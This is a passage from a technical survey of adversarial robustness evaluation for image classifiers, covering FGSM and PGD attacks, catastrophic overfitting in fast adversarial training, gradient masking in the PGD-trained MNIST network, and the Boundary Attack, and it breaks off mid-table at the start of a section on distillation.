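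There is no such guarantee for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and FGSM's success against them supports that view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can still fool them because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which may be right even when the linear estimate of the rise in loss is poor. But when FGSM fails on a deep network, that does not prove the network is robust.

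### Many steps

The obvious improvement is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call this the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts at the original image and repeats

new image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient at the current image))

where α is the step size and "clip" brings any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of the original. They used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale, with 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16.

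PGD adds random starting points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the version that most of the later results in this section use:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region, which in the ℓ∞ norm just means clipping each change to between −ε and ε.
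4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error.

Wong and colleagues tested their networks with an attack that uses 50 steps of size 2/255 and 10 restarts, which later papers call PGD-50-10. It may compute up to 500 gradients per image, while FGSM computes one.

### An image on which FGSM overshoots

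Suppose that an attacker can change an image along one direction only, by an amount d. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and it happens to be

m(d) = (d − 2)(d − 6) ÷ 12

The classifier is wrong when the margin m is negative, which happens for d between 2 and 6. The true distance is therefore 2, though strictly the errors begin just above 2. At d = 0, m is 1 and its slope is −2/3, so FGSM increases d and moves directly to d = ε.

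| ε | Margin after FGSM | Result of FGSM | Lowest margin within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | Fails | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Succeeds | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.33 | Succeeds | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.25 | Succeeds | −0.33 |
| 8 | 1.00 | Fails | −0.33 |
| 10 | 2.67 | Fails | −0.33 |

At ε = 8, the linear approximation predicts a margin of −4.33. The actual margin is 1, the same as for the unaltered image, because the FGSM step lands past the region where the classifier is wrong. At ε = 10, the attack makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. For a test set of such images, the true curve drops to zero at ε = 2 and stays there, but the FGSM curve rises again at ε = 6.

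PGD with a step of 1 and ε = 8, starting from the original image, moves to 1, 2, 3 and 4. It stops at 4 because the slope is zero there. The margin at that point is −0.33, so the attack succeeds. From a random start at 7, the slope has the opposite sign, and PGD moves back down to 4. A start at −8 would need 11 steps to get past 2, so a 10-step run from there would fail, which is one reason for using restarts.

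In this example, the FGSM step went in the right direction but too far, so trying shorter steps in the same direction would fix the problem. Shorter steps would not help if the first gradient pointed the wrong way, which can also happen in networks trained on single-step attacks.

### FGSM training on MNIST, 2014

Earlier methods of finding adversarial examples required a slow optimization for every image, which made training on such examples impractical. FGSM is fast enough that Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples throughout training. They used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and gave equal weight to the loss on the original digits and the loss on their FGSM versions at ε = 0.25.

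Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the gradient's direction mattered. Accuracy on ordinary digits also improved slightly. It was reasonable to see this as progress against adversarial examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the network had become "somewhat resistant".

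One of their results looks suspicious in hindsight. FGSM examples made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, more than the 17.9% caused by examples made on that network itself. A white-box attack should cause at least as many errors as examples made on another network. The difference is small, but with 10,000 test digits, chance would not easily produce it.

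### Label leaking on ImageNet, 2016

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier from Google. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each adversarial image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of the 50,000 unaltered test images correctly, and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8. Its true accuracy at that ε can't be higher than 76.6%, so the FGSM figure was at least 12 points too high. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. The pattern is also simple and predictable, and a network that sees millions of examples can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues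 also found slight leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, on 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3.

The leak disappears if the attack does not use the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also trained on a variant that takes one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table compares a network trained this way with an ordinary one, under the single-step attack and its iterative version. ε is on the 0–255 scale and the other figures are percentages.

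| ε | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | Trained on least-likely steps, one step | Ordinary, one step | Trained on least-likely steps, iterative | Ordinary, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 74.0 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 87.0 | 73.9 | 29.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

At ε = 8, the trained network leads by 47.3 points under the single-step attack and by 1.2 points under the iterative attack. The single-step attack overstated the ordinary network's accuracy by at least 25 points and the trained network's by at least 71, and that difference accounts for almost all of the single-step lead. Removing the label leak made the curve look plausible, with accuracy a few points below the clean value at every ε, but no more accurate as a measure of robustness. The curve's only visible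 oddity is the slight rise from 73.5% to 74.5%.

Kurakin and colleagues reported the collapse and advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness. They suggested using the network's predicted label instead. That setting later caused one of the flawed evaluations in Zimmermann and colleagues' study.

They also saw some reason for optimism about black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the network. At ε = 16, FGSM examples that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled another 47% to 59% of the time, compared with only 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely attack. If the stronger iterative attacks rarely transfer and the network withstands the single-step attacks that do, it should be fairly safe from black-box attacks. This argument assumes that the network really does withstand single-step attacks.

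### A network that weakens the attack, 2017

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can reach a low loss on single-step adversarial examples without becoming robust. Training on these examples minimizes the loss on whatever the attack produces, which can happen in two very different ways. The network can become robust, so that no small change to an image does much harm, or its loss surface can become so curved near each image that one gradient no longer leads to the harmful changes. The training procedure can't distinguish these outcomes because both give a low training loss.

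They examined the Inception v3 network from the 2016 study and a second network, Inception ResNet v2, trained in the same way. Both had trained on the least-likely-class step, so label leaking was not the explanation. On ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack produced, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The similarity in direction between the two attacks' changes to the image also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction). The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so a check for vanishing gradients would not have detected a problem.

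Tramèr and colleagues then built an attack to get round the curvature. It first moves every colour value by a small amount α, up or down at random, and only then computes the gradient and spends the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α × (random signs)

adversarial image = x′ + (ε − α) × sign(gradient at x′)

The attack still computes only one gradient, but at a point some distance from the original image. They set α to half of ε and tested 10,000 images at ε = 16/256. Their error rates, converted to percent accuracy, were as follows.

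| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| One gradient step | 30.4 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 78.6 |
| Random step, then gradient step | 20.0 | 35.2 | 43.7 | 62.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7 | 41.7 | 30.1 | 58.4 |
| Strongest transferred attack | 48.8 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 65.5 |

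Adding a random step before the gradient step cut the trained Inception v3's accuracy under attack from 73.4% to 35.2%. This was more effective than taking two gradient steps, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, however, adding a second gradient step lowered accuracy more than adding the random step did.

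The strongest transferred black-box attack reduced the trained Inception v3's accuracy to 59.2%, compared with 73.4% under the single-step attack with full access to the network. The transferred examples came from undefended networks, whose gradients were not distorted.

Training on single-step attacks made the attack itself produce weaker examples. Single-step examples made on ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on another network, Inception v4, while those made on the trained version caused 31.1%. If the trained networks had simply memorized the attack, examples made on them should have fooled other networks as often as before.

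To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. This helped against transferred attacks, raising Inception ResNet v2's accuracy under the strongest of them from 65.5% to 73.0%. The network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences. When attackers had full access, however, iterative attacks and the random-first-step attack worked about as well as before. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) lists the method among those that remain vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

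Adding the random first step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. On MNIST, a network trained this way had more than 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2018 the usual view was that adversarial training needed PGD, the attack used to train the MNIST network. Training with N steps of PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues questioned this view in 2020 with a small change to FGSM training. They started from a uniformly random point within ε of the image, took one signed gradient step of 1.25ε and clipped the resulting perturbation to ε.

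On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard 18-layer network trained this way kept 46.06% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Training with seven steps of PGD gave 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12 on the same hardware. Exact verification is possible for small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The FGSM-trained MNIST network had 97.53% accuracy under PGD and 96.8% verified accuracy, a difference of less than one point, so single-step training produced real robustness at least in this case.

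However, the method depended on the random start and the step size. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the random start, and also with a random start and a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255. Clean accuracy was about 85% or 86% in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues found that these networks became robust at first and then suddenly lost their robustness, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. They suggested checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses. With this early stopping, the run without a random start had 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

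In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) and recorded the collapse. Until around epoch 23, FGSM and PGD were almost equally strong attacks, with average losses never more than 5% apart. Then accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the network's robustness had doubled.

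A random start raises the ε at which this failure occurs but doesn't prevent it. In their tests, plain FGSM training worked up to an ε of 6/255, and the random-start version worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start version had 0% accuracy under PGD.

Plots of accuracy against ε in this line of research differ from the usual accuracy-versus-epsilon curves because each point shows a different network, trained and tested at the same ε. A sudden drop to zero at 10/255 means that training failed at that setting, not that one network withstands 9/255 and always fails at 10/255.

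### What happens to the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is near an image with a quantity they call gradient alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it, averaged over many images. It is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

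The researchers reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small random differences between neighbouring pixels. On unaltered images, this filter's output was mostly negative, so the units behind it were switched off. A little noise switched on nearly half of them. Since the gradient passes only through units that are on, it changed almost completely. When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so the explanation is established only for the tiny network.

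Gradient alignment also helps to explain why the failure is delayed. A freshly initialized network has well-aligned gradients (0.85 in the paper's 18-layer network), so FGSM finds strong adversarial examples early on and training makes the network more robust. Training fails only after the weights have changed enough to make the loss surface more curved.

A random start makes the training examples more varied, but that variety does not seem to be why it helps. Wong and colleagues thought that the network needed to see changes from the whole permitted region, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's training examples to the corners of the region, so that every value again moved by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the network did not need the variety.

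They proposed instead that the random start works by making the changes shorter. After clipping, the average Euclidean length of a change is at most

√n × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With the recommended α of 1.25ε, this is about 0.89ε√n. At ε = 8/255, that equals the length of a plain FGSM step of 7.1/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start (both with early stopping).

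### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average of (1 − cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within ε)

The network then incurs a penalty if it reduces its training loss by bending the loss surface. Computing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over five training runs.

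| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-50-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

A second gradient step does not reliably prevent collapse. Two-step PGD at 16/255 averages 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, apparently because only some runs collapsed. A researcher who trained only one network could have reported either result.

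A remedy that acts on gradients might cause gradient masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 44.5% for GradAlign and 42.8% for the random start, two to three points lower than under PGD. The robustness is real by this test, but GradAlign's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. The paper measured robust accuracy on only 1,000 images, so a lead that small is not reliable.

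de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy, which they call N-FGSM. It adds noise of up to 2ε to each colour value, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result to within ε of the original. The training images may therefore differ from the originals by up to 3ε. This is allowed because ε limits the attacker, not the person who trains the network.

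N-FGSM avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every ε tested and matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the computation. At 10/255, where the simple random start had failed in the 2020 study, its accuracy was 41.56% under PGD-50-10. Adding a published regularizer (an extra penalty in the training loss) raised this to 44.97%. Ten-step PGD training gave better robust accuracy, and its advantage grew with ε.

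N-FGSM's changes are longer than those of plain FGSM, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes prevent the collapse. The amount of noise relative to the step seems to matter more. At ε = 8/255, noise of up to ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy with a step of 1.25ε and zero with a step of 1.5ε. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface much as GradAlign does. Their plots of the surface are consistent with this, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

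Two studies disagree about which method collapses on ImageNet at 6/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 study, plain FGSM training kept 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM training with a random start kept 0.1%. de Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating their ImageNet runs with different random seeds would have been too expensive, so one or both results may be due to chance.

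### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Catastrophic overfitting is still an open problem. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by type, including added noise and step sizes that adapt during training, and proposes another method based on second-order information (how the gradient itself changes). *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing fast training methods, which the field needed because results depend so much on the training schedule and random seed.

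Several recent papers look for the cause of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack starts to produce a few training examples whose loss is lower after the attack step than before it. The one-dimensional image above shows the same effect at ε = 10, where FGSM raises the margin from 1 to 2.67. Penalizing such examples prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments with little extra computation.

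*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image's content. The trigger here would be the FGSM pattern, which would explain why FGSM accuracy rises sharply instead of holding steady. Kurakin and colleagues said something similar about label leaking ten years earlier. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that after the collapse the network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. These accounts may all describe the same event, and it is not yet clear which, if any, identifies the cause.

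### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains useful for training because an epoch takes only about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in about six minutes. The original PGD training code took more than 80 hours on the same hardware, though much of the speedup came from faster training schedules that shorten PGD training too. Regular PGD tests on a small batch are still advisable during training, because neither clean accuracy nor FGSM accuracy reveals the collapse.

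FGSM can only set an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy. In the 2014 MNIST experiment, it caused 89.4% errors on the ordinary network at ε = 0.25, so that network's true robust accuracy there was at most 10.6%. The 17.9% error rate after adversarial training shows only that the trained network's true robust accuracy was at most 82.1%, and the examples generated against the ordinary network lower that limit to 80.4%.

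## The PGD-trained MNIST network

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD instead of single-step attacks to train a small MNIST network, which kept about 89% accuracy at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over almost four years, other researchers attacked a network trained this way and lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. The paper's curve for ℓ2 attacks greatly overstated the network's accuracy.

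### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked for the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst it can to each image:

minimize over θ the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here x is the image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The attacker tries to maximize the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to lower that maximum. Nobody can compute the maximum for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random start for each image, then updated the weights using the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this update if the attack finds the true worst case and the loss is smooth. Neither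 condition quite holds here, but the training loss still fell steadily.

The method depends on how close PGD gets to the maximum loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist that such attacks wouldn't find.

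Robustness also required a larger network. The smallest one tested, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn the digits with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples it gave every image the same label. The final network had 32 and 64 filters in those layers.

### Accuracy at 0.3 and the public challenge

An ordinary network of this design had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The PGD-trained network did much better.

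| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 95.6 |
| Strongest transferred attack | 95.4 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 |

The order of the results is reassuring, since iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than the single-step attack, and white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones. But accuracy was still falling as the attack got longer, so 89.3% was probably not the lowest accuracy an attack could reach.

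Mądry and colleagues invited others to lower the network's accuracy in a public contest, *mnist challenge* (2017). They trained a second network in the same way, published the code and kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The most effective of these black-box attacks reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%.

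In October 2017 the organizers released the weights. A white-box leaderboard opened the next month with the network's accuracy at 89.62% under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. A new attack reduced this to 88.79% in August 2018, and by early 2020 the record was 88.06%. The last two record-setting attacks, in 2020 and 2021, together fooled the network on only six more digits, lowering its accuracy to 88.00%. The contest closed in May 2022.

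The 88.00% is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and combining the entries digit by digit might lower it. Still, the entries used quite different search methods, and those listed from 2019 onwards all left accuracy between 88.0% and 88.6%. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients and left accuracy at 88.25%. If gradient masking were hiding many ℓ∞ errors, Square Attack should have found more of them.

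### The fall beyond 0.3

Mądry and colleagues also plotted the network's accuracy under 100-step PGD for ℓ∞ values of epsilon from 0 to 0.4. Accuracy stays high up to the training epsilon and drops sharply soon after.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the publicly released network with a large set of methods. The network kept 88% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.3, but the median adversarial distance was 0.34, so accuracy had fallen to 50% by that point. It lost about 11 points between 0 and 0.3 and another 38 between 0.3 and 0.34, where the curve was more than twenty times as steep.

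The trained weights suggest why. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, the network used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. For a pixel of value v, such a filter outputs

max(0, αv − β)

where α and β are fixed numbers. The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α, so the filter works as a threshold. Nobody designed this into the network; it came out of the training.

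Thresholds work well on MNIST because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a threshold in between still separates them. Suppose the threshold is 0.35. The first layer then removes any smaller change to a black pixel. Once ε passes 0.35, the attacker can push every black pixel over the threshold at once, and accuracy collapses. Mądry and colleagues likewise suspected that training had tuned the thresholds to the ε used in training. Accuracy declined more smoothly for their CIFAR-10 network, which was trained at 8/255 on photographs with many intermediate pixel values.

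Thresholding explains much of the ℓ∞ robustness, but apparently not all of it. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, and reported robustness similar to that of the PGD-trained one. Schott and colleagues also tested a rounding network, which had the same median distance as the PGD-trained network, 0.34, but only 64% accuracy at 0.3, compared with the PGD-trained network's 88%. Rounding at 0.5 protects pixels that are fully black or white, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can still flip any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8, and the edges of handwritten strokes contain many of those. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image.

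### Whether the fall is a flaw

The training objective includes only the loss from changes up to 0.3, so a network can do well on it while being robust at 0.3 and fragile at 0.35. Kurakin and colleagues had varied ε during training to avoid a similar problem.

But a person who can read a digit at ε = 0.3 can usually still read it at 0.35, so the fall matters to anyone who wants a classifier that fails only when people do. It also affects comparisons between classifiers. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that fits a separate generative model to each of the ten digits and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. A version that also rounds the pixels scored 77% at ε = 0.3, 11 points behind the PGD-trained network, but its median distance was 0.44, and it was well ahead at ε = 0.35.

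That lead is uncertain. Schott and colleagues warned that the structure of their classifier prevents attackers from computing its gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. They compensated with estimated gradients, gradient-free attacks and an attack designed for the classifier, but its attack gap could still be larger than the PGD-trained network's. They were still right to object to comparing the two at 0.3 alone, because the PGD-trained network had been trained at exactly that budget.

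### The ℓ2 curve

An early version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented the ℓ2 curve as a further success. It reported "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 attacks even at ε = 4.5, although the network had trained only on ℓ∞ changes. It also said in the same paragraph that changes of about this size could confuse a person. This made the result suspicious, because a small network was apparently keeping the original label on images that people might reasonably have relabelled.

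Schott and colleagues ran many ℓ2 attacks on the PGD-trained network and on an ordinary one. For each attack, the table lists the median distance to the adversarial examples it found and the network's accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

| Attack | Ordinary, median | Ordinary, accuracy (%) | PGD-trained, median | PGD-trained, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.4 | 48 | None found | 96 |
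| DeepFool (iterative, uses gradients) | 1.2 | 18 | 9.0 | 91 |
| BIM | 1.1 | 13 | 4.8 | 88 |
| BIM, gradients estimated from outputs | 1.1 | 37 | 3.4 | 88 |
| Transferred | 1.1 | 14 | 3.7 | 94 |
| Pointwise Attack (labels only) | 3.4 | 91 | 1.9 | 71 |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 1.2 | 21 | 1.4 | 37 |
| Worst result for each image | 1.1 | 8 | 1.4 | 35 |

BIM was the strongest single attack on the ordinary network. On the PGD-trained network it left 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, left 37%. The PGD-trained network's lead over the ordinary network is 75 points under BIM alone, but 27 points when each image is scored by its worst result across attacks. The lead shrinks because BIM overstated the PGD-trained network's accuracy by at least 53 points and the ordinary network's by at least 5. The original ℓ2 plot had implied a median distance above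 5, more than three times the 1.4 that the Boundary Attack found.

Mądry and colleagues later revised their paper, adding a Boundary Attack curve to the plot and writing that PGD "significantly overestimates the robustness of the model" in the ℓ2 norm. They maintained that the network still resisted ℓ2 changes better than an ordinary one. Schott and colleagues had described its ℓ2 distances as no larger than those of undefended networks, but their own accuracy figures, 35% for the PGD-trained network and 8% for an undefended one, support Mądry and colleagues' claim.

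In the ℓ0 norm, the PGD-trained network was less robust than the ordinary one. Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores the original pixels one at a time wherever this keeps the label wrong. The attack changed a median of 4 pixels for the PGD-trained network and 9 for the ordinary one. With 12 pixels allowed, it reduced accuracy to 0% for the PGD-trained network and 19% for the ordinary one.

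### Why PGD missed the ℓ2 errors

An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels. With the illustrative threshold of 0.35, raising 16 black pixels just far enough to cross it takes an ℓ2 length of

√16 × 0.35 = 1.4

which is the median distance in the table. PGD has trouble finding such a change because the filter's output is flat for dark pixels. If a pixel is black, its gradient is zero, so PGD leaves it alone and spends the budget on pixels that are already above the threshold. Estimating the gradient from the classifier's outputs doesn't help, because a tiny change to a black pixel doesn't alter them.

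For ℓ∞ changes within 0.3, the zero gradient is accurate, because changing those black pixels has no effect. It is misleading only when the attacker may change a pixel enough to cross the threshold.

Random starts help PGD much more in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a random start lifts about one black pixel in 16 above 0.35, giving those pixels gradients that PGD can follow. A random ℓ2 change of length 1.5, spread over all 784 pixels, moves each by only about 0.05, so almost none rise above 0.35. This may be why PGD revealed the collapse in the ℓ∞ curve but not the one in the ℓ2 curve.

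### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided gradients by reversing the direction of the search. Most attacks start at the original image and look for an error. The Boundary Attack starts at an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original:

1. Draw images of random pixel values until the classifier gives one a label other than the original's.
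2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same.
3. Ask the classifier for a label. If it gives the original's correct label, undo the step and try another direction.
4. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and ask again. Keep this step only if the label remains wrong.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no further progress is possible.

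The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close up, the boundary between right and wrong labels should look almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long. The attack also shortens the step towards the original image when too many attempts fail, and it has converged when that step is close to zero.

Thresholds do not stop this search, because it starts from a random image in which many pixels are already over the threshold. It never has to find out which black pixels would matter if they were brighter. As the attack moves towards the original, it can darken the bright pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. Any leftover brightness below the threshold has no effect on the label, so the attack can remove it to get closer to the original. The flat region that leaves PGD without a gradient to follow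 therefore makes this part of the search easier.

The Boundary Attack needs far more computation than gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, it used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. It can also miss the smallest change that fools the network. Ten runs on one image ended at two different solutions, although with similar distances. On an ordinary MNIST network, the Boundary Attack found a median ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, compared with about 1.3 for a strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner (both converted from the paper's mean squared errors). So its success on the PGD-trained network is better evidence that gradients failed badly there than that the attack itself is strong.

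Later attacks used the same idea more efficiently. Boundary Attack++ estimates a useful direction from the labels near the boundary and, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), needs significantly fewer queries. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) also starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary, but it uses gradients and takes about as long to run as PGD. Gradients should be more informative at the boundary than at the original digit because the pixels responsible for the error are already above the threshold.

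### Training for several norms

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that gradient masking persists on MNIST even when networks are trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, the obvious remedy if robustness in one norm doesn't carry over to others. The networks still learned thresholds, which protected them from ℓ∞ changes and hid ℓ1 and ℓ2 errors from the gradient attacks used in training. This goes against the hope that PGD is too strong for a network to beat by masking.

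Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone seemed to become robust in that norm. But the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under those gradient attacks than the networks trained on them, because of its masking. A researcher comparing the networks by this loss would have wrongly chosen the ℓ∞-trained one.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found the same masking in networks trained on several norms, and a strong correlation between thresholding filters and weakness to label-only ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. On a network this small, inspecting the first layer is an easy way to learn that a gradient-based ℓ2 curve needs checking. "Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" suggests training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, and says both could be resource-intensive.

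## Distillation, saturated networks and logit pairing

The PGD-trained MNIST network left ℓ2 attacks without a gradient to follow because its filters ignored dark pixels. A gradient can also disappear because the computer rounds it to zero. Rounding explains the high accuracies reported for two defences, defensive distillation and saturated networks, and it appeared again in 2025 in an undefended classifier of ballot marks. A third defence, adversarial logit pairing, left PGD a usable gradient, but PGD needed many more steps than the defence's original evaluation allowed.

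### How large logits erase the gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives each label a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ ÷ (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

Most attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to a wrong label's logit is that label's probability. For the correct label's logit, the slope is p minus 1. The attack multiplies these slopes by the effect of each pixel on the logits to get the gradient for the pixels.

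Take an image with three possible labels, of which the first is correct, and then multiply all its logits by 100.

| Logits | Probabilities as stored | Slopes of the loss |
|---|---|---|
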